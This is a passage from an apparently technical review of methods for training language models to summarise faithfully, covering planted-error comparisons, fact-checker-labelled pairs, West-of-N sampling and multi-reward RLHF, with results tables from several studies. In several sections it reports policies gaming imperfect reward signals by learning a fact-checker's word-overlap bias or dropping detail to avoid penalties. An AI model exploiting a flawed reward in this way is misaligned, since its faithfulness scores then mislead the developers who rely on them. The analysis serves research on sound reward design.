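Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 plant errors in summaries of hospital notes. The model first lists edits that each add or omit something, then makes them. Mishra and colleagues trained summarisers directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A doctor and two medical students checked ten samples and judged that only 54% of GPT-4's edits caused a hallucination (72% of the omissions and 35% of the additions). They evidently counted a missing fact as an error. Omitting a fact does not make a summary unfaithful, so these comparisons partly taught completeness.

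They tried SALT as well as DPO, because they worried that DPO would reward and punish the same words when two summaries are nearly identical. SALT lines up the two summaries and lowers the probability of words that appear only in the damaged one. The worry applies only to words after the first edit, which follow different text in each summary. Earlier words have the same probability in both, so they cancel in the DPO loss. Two medical students looked for missing or incorrect information in 50 summaries, comparing Llama 2 7B trained with each method against a version trained only to imitate the reference summaries. They preferred the DPO model in 60% of cases, which could be chance, and the SALT model in 74%.

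### TrueBrief: how much damage to do

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) of JPMorgan studied error injection as a way to make small language models summarise more faithfully. They too trained the policy directly, with DPO. In each comparison, the better summary is the reference summary of a news article, and the worse one is the same summary after two rounds of error injection.

The first round plants intrinsic errors. A language-processing tool lists the names, dates and numbers in the summary, and a language model supplies "a close but different value" for each. The prompt contains only the list, so a replacement may not fit the sentence around it. The second round is meant to plant extrinsic errors. Llama 3.1 8B paraphrases part of the summary and is prompted to preserve the meaning but also to "feel free to enhance the sentence with relevant details". It is given only the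 sentence, so any detail it adds is a guess. It rewrites one sentence in the low dose, and half or all of the sentences in the high dose.

To score the trained models, GPT-4o split each summary into single statements and checked them against the article. The score is the share of statements that the article supports. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, it varied with the recipe:

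| Errors planted in the worse summary | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Entities only | 0.71 |
| Entities and high-dose additions | 0.71 |
| Entities and low-dose additions | 0.77 |
| Entities and both doses | 0.74 |

Lakara and colleagues conclude that uncontrolled injection teaches the model the style of the better summaries instead of their faithfulness. This is plausible because, after a high dose, most of the worse summary is in Llama's prose while the better one is still the reference, so DPO can lower its loss by moving the policy towards the reference's style. A similar problem occurs in search engines, which developers train on pairs of relevant and irrelevant documents. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) describes how irrelevant documents written by a language model carry stylistic marks that the search model learns as a shortcut, and proposes a training change that suppresses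 this shortcut.

But Lakara and colleagues did not measure style, so this conclusion is an inference from the table. It also doesn't explain the result for swapping entities. Those swaps keep the original's wording almost intact, so the pairs should teach the least about style, yet they did no better than planting no errors. Perhaps a small model mostly makes other kinds of mistakes. Or the differences may be noise, because the 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04 and the table's values span only 0.06.

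The low dose could also have worked by teaching the model to write shorter summaries, since adding details makes a paraphrase longer and Lakara and colleagues found that longer summaries score lower on faithfulness. However, the DPO model's summaries were rated slightly more complete than the untrained model's (2.66 against 2.57 out of 5), so it had probably not just learned to write less.

Larger models gained less:

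| Model size | Untrained | Fine-tuned on good summaries | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

At 3B and 7B, fine-tuning on the good summaries did as well as DPO, so the planted errors added nothing measurable. Even the gain at 0.5B is uncertain, because a fuller version of the results gives the untrained model 0.74 instead of 0.72. Lakara and colleagues conclude from the table that preference training helps small models most, but the scoring may partly explain this pattern. The same GPT-4o procedure gave an average score of 0.97 to summaries that people had marked as free of hallucinations, so a 7B model that starts at 0.95 has almost no room to improve on this measure.

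### Four planted errors

A slightly longer version of the invented library report shows how planted errors differ: *The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library in March. It blamed a fall in visits and expects to save £200,000 a year. Staff will move to the Park Street branch.* A faithful summary is: *The council will close the Mill Road library because visits have fallen, saving £200,000 a year.*

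| Error | Change to the summary | Cue that needs no source |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Mill Road" becomes "Park Street" | None |
| Number | "£200,000" becomes "£187,000" | Weak: the figure is less round |
| Cause | "visits have fallen" becomes "visits have risen" | Strong: libraries rarely close because they are busy |
| Unsupported addition | Adds "a blow to the families who have relied on it for generations" | Strong: 28 words against 16, and a change of tone |

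Of the four planted errors, only the wrong name can't be caught without reading the source. Checking that every name in the summary appears in the source would miss it, because both streets are mentioned there. The wrong cause is the most misleading of the four. A reward model can label that pair correctly by preferring the more plausible sentence, but a model that does this would mark down a faithful summary of a report in which a busy library really did close. Zahraei and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they tested a reward model on documents that contradict accepted facts.

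Planting all four errors in one summary would make the problem worse. Once the model scores the two summaries far apart because of the extra length, it learns little about the name. It would learn more from four comparisons with one error each. The developer could also remove the strong cues, for example by blaming the closure on a leaking roof, which is as plausible as a fall in visits, and by adding a supported detail of the same length to the original summary.

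### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained fact-checkers on two kinds of planted error: FactCC's swaps, and the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, which is more likely than the best one to contain mistakes. The fact-checkers scored over 90% on planted errors held back from training. On errors that summarisers had made themselves, they scored 64% to 77% for CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 51% to 54% for BBC articles, where guessing would give 50%.

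Summarisers can make errors that swapping one name for another doesn't produce. One summariser wrote that two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The place name is correct, but the summariser joined two facts wrongly while compressing them.

Training on human labels of natural errors worked better, but only for similar summaries. With 2,000 BBC summaries in which annotators had marked which words were wrong, accuracy on BBC summaries reached 78.7%. The best fact-checker trained on those labels scored 55.9% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. So part of the apparent gap between planted and natural errors would exist between any two collections of errors.

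Those summarisers are long out of date, and language models now plant errors far more subtly than a program that swaps words. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, still caution that detectors that catch synthetic errors may not catch natural ones. The clearest recent numbers come from *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), which tested fact-checkers on answers to questions about a supplied text. One of its three benchmarks, HaluEval, uses errors from a model told to answer wrongly, while the other two use errors that models made without being told to. The scores are F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right, and has a maximum of 1.

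| Benchmark | Errors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Fine-tuned 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Prompted | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.694 | 0.663 |

The fine-tuned model scored 0.17 higher than the judge on prompted errors, but only 0.05 higher on one natural benchmark and 0.03 lower on the other. It had probably learned to detect some feature that prompted errors share besides being wrong. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn the same thing.

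Chen and colleagues trained and tested the model within each benchmark, so this comparison does not test transfer. HaluEval also has far more examples (20,000, against 989 and 3,224), and half of its answers are wrong, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Its shorter source texts explain little of the difference, because the fine-tuned model still reached an F1 of only 0.725 on TRIVIA+ answers with sources under 1,000 characters.

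*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports an apparently conflicting result. It tested methods that compare the overall meaning of an answer and its source. These methods easily caught errors made by swapping answers between questions, with no false alarms, but on HaluEval they also flagged every faithful answer. The paper treats HaluEval's errors as real, although Chen and colleagues class them as prompted. Together, the two results suggest that prompted errors can stay on topic and look subtle but still have features that a trained model detects almost every time.

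The best evidence that training on planted errors can teach a model to catch real ones comes from peer reviews of scientific papers. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained fact-checkers only on reviews with planted errors, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 errors. The best fact-checker caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms if it judged whole reviews. Scores barely changed when a different language model planted the errors, so the fact-checkers had not simply learned one model's habits, though every model followed the same instructions. The real errors were made by reviewers, so the result is weak evidence about detecting a summariser's errors.

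Even the newest of these tests use answers from models released in 2024 or earlier, so it is still unclear how closely planted errors resemble the mistakes of current models.

### Filtering the errors, or taking them from the model

One response is adversarial filtering, in which the developer trains a simple model on the comparisons and keeps only those it gets wrong. In the library example, this would probably remove the comparisons with the busy library and the extra clause and keep the one with the swapped street. However, the filter can also collect mislabeled comparisons, because a model that judges one correctly is marked wrong.

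Filtering for correct labels has the opposite weakness, in that it can keep too many easy examples. *FaithLens* (2025), on training a fact-checker with synthetic data, notes this problem and adds a separate filter for diversity. Qiu and colleagues filtered AMRFact's data by discarding an edited summary if the original summary still implied it, since the edit had then changed nothing important, or if it had strayed too far from the article. The filter raised accuracy on natural errors from 61.1% to 68.2%. Applied to FactCC's data, it raised accuracy from 57.4% to 65.8% while cutting a million examples to about 81,000. Qiu and colleagues had set the filter's thresholds using natural errors from the same benchmark, which may account for some of the gain. Filtering can also leave telltale marks in the errors, as it did in HaluEval.

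The other response is to use mistakes a model makes by itself. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4 correct summaries written by a small model, so that the errors were natural and the better summary was the synthetic one. Annotators thought only 12% of the deletions GPT-4 proposed made a summary more factual, and they preferred the corrected version just 27% of the time, so most of the labels were probably wrong. Llama 2 did much worse when trained on these comparisons than with ordinary fine-tuning. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the small model's errors were too simple for a larger model to learn from. Current models are better editors, but the errors would still have to come from the policy itself or a similar model.

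SCOPE, which mixes tokens from a model that can see the source with tokens from one that cannot, is a compromise. Both models are versions of the policy, so the false content reflects the policy's own tendencies. But the mixing forces errors at random points, which may not be where the policy would make them on its own. Duong and colleagues say the ideal would be to sample ordinary summaries from the fine-tuned model and pick out the unfaithful ones. They decided against this because unfaithful text was too hard to detect automatically.

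## Comparisons made by scoring ordinary summaries with fact-checkers

Some researchers use automatic fact-checkers to find the policy's own unfaithful summaries, an approach Duong and colleagues decided against. They sample several summaries of a document from the policy, score each with a fact-checker, and pair a high-scoring summary with a low-scoring one. Neither summary carries traces of editing, but the label depends entirely on the fact-checker, and fact-checkers make a lot of mistakes.

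### How fact-checkers work and what they miss

Entailment checkers, such as the early FactCC, use a model that predicts whether one text follows from another. Feeding in a whole article at once works poorly, so newer checkers divide the texts. SummaC compares every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source, and a small trained network turns the grid of results into one score. AlignScore compares longer chunks, keeps the best match for each chunk of the summary, and averages those scores. Checking one sentence at a time can miss errors in how sentences connect, and *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) found that FactCC and SummaC reacted little to them.

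A question-answering checker such as QuestEval picks out key phrases in the summary, writes a question that each phrase would answer, and then answers it from the source. Suppose a summary of the library report names Park Street as the branch the council will close, when that branch will actually receive the staff. The checker answers "Which library will close?" from the source and gets "Mill Road", which doesn't match the summary. The method is slow because it runs several models in a row, and it can only catch errors that its questions cover.

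Similarity checkers measure how closely the summary resembles the source. The oldest count shared words. *FactSim* (2026) found that such scores moved erratically, both when a sentence was reworded without changing its meaning and when it was contradicted. SBERTScore instead turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and finds the closest source sentence for each summary sentence:

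$$\text{SBERTScore}(S,D)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max_{d\in D}\cos(s,d)$$

Here $S$ and $D$ are the sentences of the summary and the document, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Swapping Mill Road for Park Street changes only two words of a sentence, so the embedding should barely change and the score should stay high. *How Far are We* found that one checker relying on embedding similarity was poor at spotting wrong names.

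The last common design, which Lakara and colleagues used with GPT-4o, scores a summary by the share of its claims that the source supports. The share does not account for omissions, so a summary that makes only one claim gets a perfect score if the source supports it.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested several checkers on unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits, and on GPT-4 rewrites meant to preserve the facts. A good checker's score should rise after a correction and stay steady after a harmless rewrite. QuestEval's and SummaC's scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. SummaC and AlignScore were among the checkers whose scores changed too much after harmless rewrites. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to give a score, did best on both tests, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source.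 When the source contradicted real facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary sources.

Newer checkers are better but still unreliable. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a company report, puts the best average balanced accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark at about 79.5%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Two of the commercial models in the report's system each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. On the same benchmark, *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that the most common mistake of the checker it studied was a bias towards word overlap.

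Making comparisons is a somewhat different task because the checker only has to rank two summaries of the same document. If it is too harsh on a whole topic, the harshness lowers both scores and cancels out. But the two summaries may differ by only one detail, and SummaC did badly in such cases.

### Near-identical pairs and two weak fact-checkers

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025) tried to get usable labels from two fact-checkers they knew to be weak. For each document, the policy generates two nearly identical summaries. One is the top result of beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once, and the other is either the runner-up from the same search or the output of greedy decoding.

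SBERTScore and SummaC then score both summaries. Their raw scores are not on the same scale, so only the order counts. For fact-checker $m$ with score $S_m$, the label is

$$P_m(y_1,y_2)=\text{sign}\big(S_m(y_1)-S_m(y_2)\big)$$

A pair is used for training only if both fact-checkers rank the same summary higher. This rule discarded 27% to 37% of 1,000 pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Ye and colleagues then trained the policy directly with DPO.

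They used two datasets of one-sentence summaries, XSum (BBC articles) and TL;DR (Reddit posts). The table shows AlignScore before and after training. For the "decoding rule" column, they used the same kinds of pair as Choi and colleagues and always labelled the top beam-search result as the better summary. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini chose summaries from the model trained with two fact-checkers over those from the starting model.

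| Dataset | Model | Before | Decoding rule | Two fact-checkers | Win rate against start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BART | 61.9 | 62.0 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| XSum | GPT-J | 59.7 | 53.5 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
| XSum | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 86.1 | 79.8 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
| XSum | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 82.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 39.0% |
| TL;DR | BART | 84.9 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 47.2% |
| TL;DR | GPT-J | 89.6 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 46.8% |
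| TL;DR | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 86.4 | 93.5 | 43.4% |
| TL;DR | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 89.1 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 40.8% |

AlignScore rose for every model. BART and GPT-J, older models that had first been fine-tuned on reference summaries, gained the most. LLaMA and DeepSeek, which had no such fine-tuning, gained between 0.7 and 2.6 points. Each score after training is the better of two runs, one with runner-up pairs and one with greedy pairs, so the smallest gains are weak evidence of improvement. On TL;DR, Ye and colleagues also trained three models on people's overall preferences, which lowered AlignScore each time.

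The comparison with the decoding rule is a little unfair, because Choi and colleagues got their best results by pairing beam search with random sampling. But it does help explain the collapse that Choi and colleagues blamed on overly similar summaries. Ye and colleagues saw the same collapse when they paired beam search with greedy decoding for BART on XSum, but only under the decoding rule:

| Top beam-search summary paired with | Similarity | Decoding rule | Two fact-checkers |
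|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.94 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.83 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Random sampling | 0.35 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

So similarity alone was not the problem. With fact-checkers choosing the labels, the two most similar kinds of pair gave the best results.

The labels made the difference, though label noise explains only part of it. BART's top result averaged 61.9 on AlignScore and its runner-up 61.5, so labeling the top result as better was probably not much more reliable than a coin toss, and the policy learned almost nothing. Greedy summaries averaged 58.9, so labeling the beam search summary as better than the greedy one should have been right more often, yet the model trained on those pairs collapsed. This is possibly because beam search and greedy decoding differ in some consistent way unrelated to facts. If the beam search summary always wins, that difference matches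 the label in every pair, and DPO can push it to an extreme. Fact-checkers sometimes score the greedy summary higher, so the difference no longer matches every label.

It made little difference overall whether the second summary was the runner-up or the greedy output. Each did better in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Ye and colleagues tried random sampling only with BART on XSum, so the evidence for preferring near-identical pairs to very different ones comes from a single model.

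### What the second fact-checker added

Ye and colleagues also trained with each fact-checker alone, and with both but no filter. These are the AlignScores on XSum with runner-up pairs:

| Model | Before | SBERTScore | SummaC | Both | Both, agreed pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
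| DeepSeek | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

Across both datasets and both kinds of pair, the model ended below its starting score in 13 of the 32 runs with one fact-checker, but in none of the 16 runs with both fact-checkers, even without the filter.

The filter itself is less impressive than the paper suggests. It raised the score in 11 of 16 runs and lowered it in five. Three runs on XSum gained 6 to 8 points, while the other 13 moved by less than 2. This makes sense if the unfiltered version keeps both fact-checkers' labels, as it appears to. A disputed pair then occurs once in each direction, and its combined loss is

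$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)-\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin between the two summaries. This is smallest when $\Delta=0$, which is where DPO starts. The two labels therefore cancel at first, and later they only hold the pair in place. Dropping such pairs removes little that would have misled the policy.

It is harder to say how much of the gain is real faithfulness. AlignScore is an entailment checker like SummaC, so it may share SummaC's mistakes. ChatGPT, asked to classify errors, did find more error-free summaries after training, but no people checked them. The best human evidence on AlignScore here comes from Choi and colleagues, who showed people 100 pairs of Reddit summaries with one summary scoring above 0.5 and the other at or below it. People chose the higher-scoring one 69 times. (Choi and colleagues also report that their model beat one trained on human preferences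 in 51% of these pairs. But they had selected the pairs so that AlignScore favoured each model in half of them, so the 51% is nearly meaningless as an overall result.)

The win rates are another reason for caution. GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of 500 documents from each dataset, so each rate has a standard error of about 2 points. Seven of the eight rates are below half, five of them clearly so. Ye and colleagues looked at the judge's reasons and found that the main one was the greater detail in the starting models' summaries. They regard dropping details as a way to avoid errors, but, as in Butcher's experiment, the policy may mainly have learned to include less.

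### When agreement between fact-checkers helps

The usual argument for combining fact-checkers is that different designs catch different errors. For this reason, *How Far are We* suggests combining them, and *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) used three checkers with different mechanisms. The value of keeping only the pairs on which the checkers agree depends instead on how often they make the same mistake.

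If two fact-checkers each label 80% of pairs correctly and err independently, they are both right on 64% of pairs, both wrong on 4%, and split on 32%. Dropping the split pairs leaves 68%, and 94% of those have the correct label. If each is right on only 70% of pairs and their errors overlap so that both are wrong on 14%, they again split on 32%, but only 79% of the remaining labels are correct. Ye and colleagues discarded about 32% of pairs, but we cannot tell from that figure which of these cases they were in.

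Agreement between the fact-checkers also means little if the two summaries don't differ factually, which must happen often when they are nearly identical. The sign rule has no minimum gap, so if both fact-checkers give a slightly higher score to the summary whose wording is closer to the source, the pair enters the training data with that summary labeled more faithful.

Requiring the checkers to agree also removes correctly labelled pairs. SBERTScore barely detects a wrong name, so it ranks the summaries in such a pair almost at random, and the filter discards about half of the wrong-name pairs that SummaC labelled correctly. Combining checkers was supposed to cover more kinds of error, but requiring agreement shifts the training data towards the errors that both can detect.

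Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give a clear example of models sharing the same mistakes. They used entailment models directly as the reward for summarising XSum articles, without using them to make comparisons. The five models in their ensemble had the same design and differed in the random seed used for pretraining. Averaging their scores barely helped. Whether the reward came from a single model or the average, the policy's summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. All five models rewarded short, vague summaries because these are easy for an article to support.

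SBERTScore and SummaC differ from each other much more than those five models do. Still, the policy that Ye and colleagues trained also left out detail, so both metrics may be biased toward summaries that omit it. They combine scores for the sentences in a summary and don't penalize omissions.

In Hobbs and Hinson's system, two of the models were both highly confident that a claim was supported in 5,911 of 29,320 cases, and the resulting verdict was right 98.7% of the time. These cases were only a fifth of the claims, and probably the easier ones. The system also counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. In a sample of about 3,000 claims, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest model did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. A developer making comparisons can discard doubtful cases, because sampling more summaries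 takes little compute.

### West-of-N: the best and worst of many

Ye and colleagues pair summaries that barely differ. In West-of-N (2024), Pace and colleagues do nearly the reverse, sampling many answers and keeping only the best and the worst. They also train a separate reward model, which makes their study closer to the subject of this report, although their target is overall quality.

For Reddit summaries, they first trained a judge on half of the human comparisons to choose between two summaries. The policy then wrote 64 summaries of each remaining post, and the judge ran a knockout tournament to find a winner and a loser. They trained the reward model on an equal mix of human comparisons and these new pairs. The table compares this method with two simpler ways of making pairs. Accuracy is agreement with held-out human labels, and the win rate is how often a separate preference model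 preferred the summary the reward model picked from 64 to an ordinary sample.

| Training comparisons | Accuracy | Win rate, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Human + two random samples, labelled by the judge | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Human + best and a random sample | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Human + best and worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training, in the second row, made the reward model slightly worse because the training data included the judge's unreliable labels for close cases. Using only the extremes avoided those cases and added 1.6 points. The reward model then matched the judge's accuracy of 72.5%. It is still useful because reinforcement learning needs a score for a single answer, and the judge can only compare two.

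Pace and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $P^*$ be the true probability that one answer is better than another, and $P_\theta$ the judge's estimate. Assume that the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$, for any prompt and any pair of answers. As N grows without limit, the following holds for every other pair $y, y'$:

$$P^*(\text{best}\succ\text{worst})\ge P_\theta(\text{best}\succ\text{worst})-\epsilon\ge P_\theta(y\succ y')-\epsilon\ge P^*(y\succ y')-2\epsilon$$

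The first and last steps use the error bound. The middle step holds because the method picks the pair the judge is most confident about. If the true preference is certain for some pair, so that $P^*(y\succ y')=1$, the chosen pair's label is correct with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$. In that case, a judge that is never off by more than 0.1 gives labels that are correct with probability at least 80%.

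The proof assumes that a pair this certain exists and that the policy will eventually produce it. With a finite sample, the same argument gives a weaker guarantee. For example, if the clearest pair among the 64 has a true probability of 0.9, the bound at $\epsilon=0.1$ is 0.7.

The assumption about $\epsilon$ is the bigger problem because $\epsilon$ has to cover the judge's worst mistake, not just its average one. If a fact-checker gives 0.9 to a comparison whose true probability is 0.05, then $\epsilon$ is at least 0.85 and the guaranteed probability is below zero. The theorem then guarantees nothing, however good the fact-checker is on other pairs.

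### Extremes of faithfulness and extremes of error

A single bad mistake is enough to spoil a pair, because the method looks for extreme scores and bad mistakes produce them. Here are three invented summaries of the library report, with the scores that a fact-checker biased towards word overlap might give:

| Summary | Faithful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the Park Street library in March. | No: wrong library | 0.97 |
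| The council will close the Mill Road library in March to save £200,000 a year. | Yes | 0.90 |
| Mill Road is losing its library because fewer people go there, and its workers will be redeployed. | Yes | 0.15 |

Suppose a fact-checker scores 64 summaries, half of them faithful. It gives an unfaithful summary the highest score and a faithful one the lowest, but it scores every other faithful summary above every other unfaithful one. If we draw one faithful and one unfaithful summary at random, the fact-checker ranks them correctly in 961 of 1,024 cases, or 94%. But if we pair the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one, the label is wrong because it marks the unfaithful summary as the better of the two.

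If the fact-checker's errors are random, comparing only the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries improves the labels. Suppose each score is the sum of real faithfulness and an independent error, both normally distributed, and that the error has three times the standard deviation of faithfulness. This might be true of a good policy, whose summaries are nearly all faithful. The label is then right about 60% of the time for two random summaries, and about 86% of the time for the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64. But only a tenth of the gap between those two scores comes from faithfulness, and the rest is error.

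Random error on that scale would do little harm because it would vary from pair to pair, but a fact-checker's errors are often systematic. If most of them come from word overlap, the summary labeled better in nearly every extreme pair will overlap much more with the source. A reward model trained on those pairs could fit the labels very well by learning to score overlap. Sampling more summaries would only find stronger examples of the same bias.

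Eisenstein and colleagues found that which summary a reward model scores highest can also depend on chance. Their reward models for Reddit summaries had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best summary out of 16 more than half the time.

Pace and colleagues checked for this problem, which they call hacking the base model, and saw no sign of it up to N = 64. GPT-4 judged the correctness of their labels, which kept improving as N grew. This is reassuring about overall quality, where the scoring model had been trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons of similar summaries, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness, where the scoring model would be a fact-checker with the biases described above.

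### Pairing high with low for faithfulness alone

Using West-of-N to train a reward model for faithfulness alone is therefore an extrapolation. Two studies from 2026 each test part of it.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) also makes comparisons from ordinary answers, in this case to legal questions, but it uses every pair of answers, not just the extremes. If the supplied documents address the question, it compares two answers on whether they attempt it, then on faithfulness, correctness and completeness, in that order, and the first difference decides the label. Discarding ties left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. The method records which quality decided each pair, so one could keep only the pairs decided by faithfulness, though the answers in those pairs might still differ in completeness.

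In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) paired summaries that scored high for faithfulness with ones that scored low, but used the pairs to train the policy directly with DPO rather than training a reward model first. Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight summaries of a hospital stay from each set of patient records. A fact-checker labelled every claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the records. A summary gained 1 point for each supported claim, lost 3 points for each contradicted claim and lost half a point for each claim not addressed, with smaller adjustments for coverage and repetition. Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if the two scores differed by at least 2 points and the numbers of claims differed by at most six. The lower-scoring summary also had to contain at least one claim that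 the fact-checker had labelled as contradicted with high confidence.

Only about 29% of those flags were correct on development data, although this was well above the 8% of all claims that really were contradicted. Liu and colleagues relied on totals to average out the noise. In the final 1,513 pairs, the better summary had an average of 0.5 claims marked as contradicted, and the worse one had 4.8.

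Training reduced the share of contradicted claims in the policy's summaries, but the size of the reduction depended on the fact-checker. The share fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured with the fact-checker that had made the training pairs, and from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured with GPT-4o, which had no part in training. The two checkers used different evidence, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a gap like this if the policy had partly learned to suit the first fact-checker. Some of the gain was real, since two researchers who compared summaries without knowing which model wrote them preferred the trained model's faithfulness in 56 of 100 judgements and the original's in 18. On records from 1,000 patients in a later version of the database, the share measured with GPT-4o fell much less, from 11.2% to 10.2%.

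Liu and colleagues also tested whether a wider gap in factuality makes better training pairs. They dropped the terms for coverage and repetition and the limit on the difference in the number of claims, and ranked summaries by their factual score per claim. The gap in claims that the fact-checker marked as contradicted grew from 4.3 to 4.8. But the higher-ranked summaries had 1.6 fewer claims than the lower-ranked ones, and the policies trained on these pairs repeated themselves more. GPT-4o marked 8.6% of these policies' claims as contradicted, compared with 7.4% for policies trained on the matched pairs and 10.2% for policies trained on random ones.

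## From comparisons to a training signal

Many of the studies so far trained the policy directly on their comparisons, mostly with DPO. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling need a score for each answer instead. A developer can get a score for one quality in several ways, some of which use no comparisons.

| Source of the score | Input | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model for each quality | Prompt, answer and, for facts, the source text | A score for each quality | Labels for every quality |
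| A reward model that reads a written principle | Prompt, answer and principle | A score for following the principle | Labels under many different principles |
| An existing fact-checker | Source text and answer | The probability that the source supports the answer | Running a large model on every answer |
| A scorer trained on a fact-checker's verdicts | A single claim | A score between 0 and 1 | Checking many claims in advance |

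### A separate reward model for each quality

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained three reward models to improve answers to questions about supplied Wikipedia passages. Human annotators marked the parts of each answer that were irrelevant or repetitive, marked those that were wrong or unsupported by the passages, and noted missing information. One reward model learned to classify each clause as relevant or not, and another to classify each sentence as factually sound or not. The third scores the completeness of the whole answer and is the only one trained on comparisons. The factuality model takes the passages as input, so it measures faithfulness to them.

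Leaving out the KL penalty, the reward for an answer is

$$R=0.3\sum_{j} r_{\text{rel}}(j)+0.5\sum_{k} r_{\text{fact}}(k)+0.3\,r_{\text{comp}}$$

where $r_{\text{rel}}(j)$ is 1 if clause $j$ is relevant and −1 if not, $r_{\text{fact}}(k)$ does the same for the facts in sentence $k$, and $r_{\text{comp}}$ is the completeness score.

The weights determine how much a gain in one quality offsets a loss in another. Suppose an answer about the Mill Road library includes the sentence "It will close in May", but the source gives March. The sentence earns 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for factual accuracy, a total of −0.2. Correcting the month would raise the total to 0.8. Deleting the sentence would raise it to 0, which is an improvement unless the completeness score falls by more than two-thirds of a point. So when a policy might get the month wrong, omitting the sentence may earn a higher reward.

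The fact model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. Its mistakes were often on sentences that heavily reworded the passages, a weakness FactCC shared, so the model may favour copying. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with only 57.2% for a reward model trained on the same workers' overall preferences. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that people judge one quality more consistently than overall quality. Collecting either the narrow labels or the overall preferences took about six minutes per question, and using three reward models added roughly 1% to training time.

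They also trained the policy with each reward model removed in turn. The two middle columns below give the share of clauses or sentences that the relevance and fact models accepted.

| Rewards used | Relevant | Factually sound | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
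| No fact reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

The policy copied long stretches of the passages when trained without the relevance reward, and gave short, direct answers that were often made up when trained without the fact reward. The scores come from the reward models used in training, so they don't show how good the answers were, but the changes in length are hard to dispute. There was no run with the fact reward alone.

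The qualities were also hard to adjust separately. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 and left the other weights alone, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that passed the fact model fell from 86% to 76%. They explain that the relevance model discouraged the policy from using the passages for background.

People found the three-reward policy's answers more complete than those of a policy trained on overall preferences in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, but with 200 questions that difference could easily be due to chance.

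### OpenGenAlign: four qualities in one score

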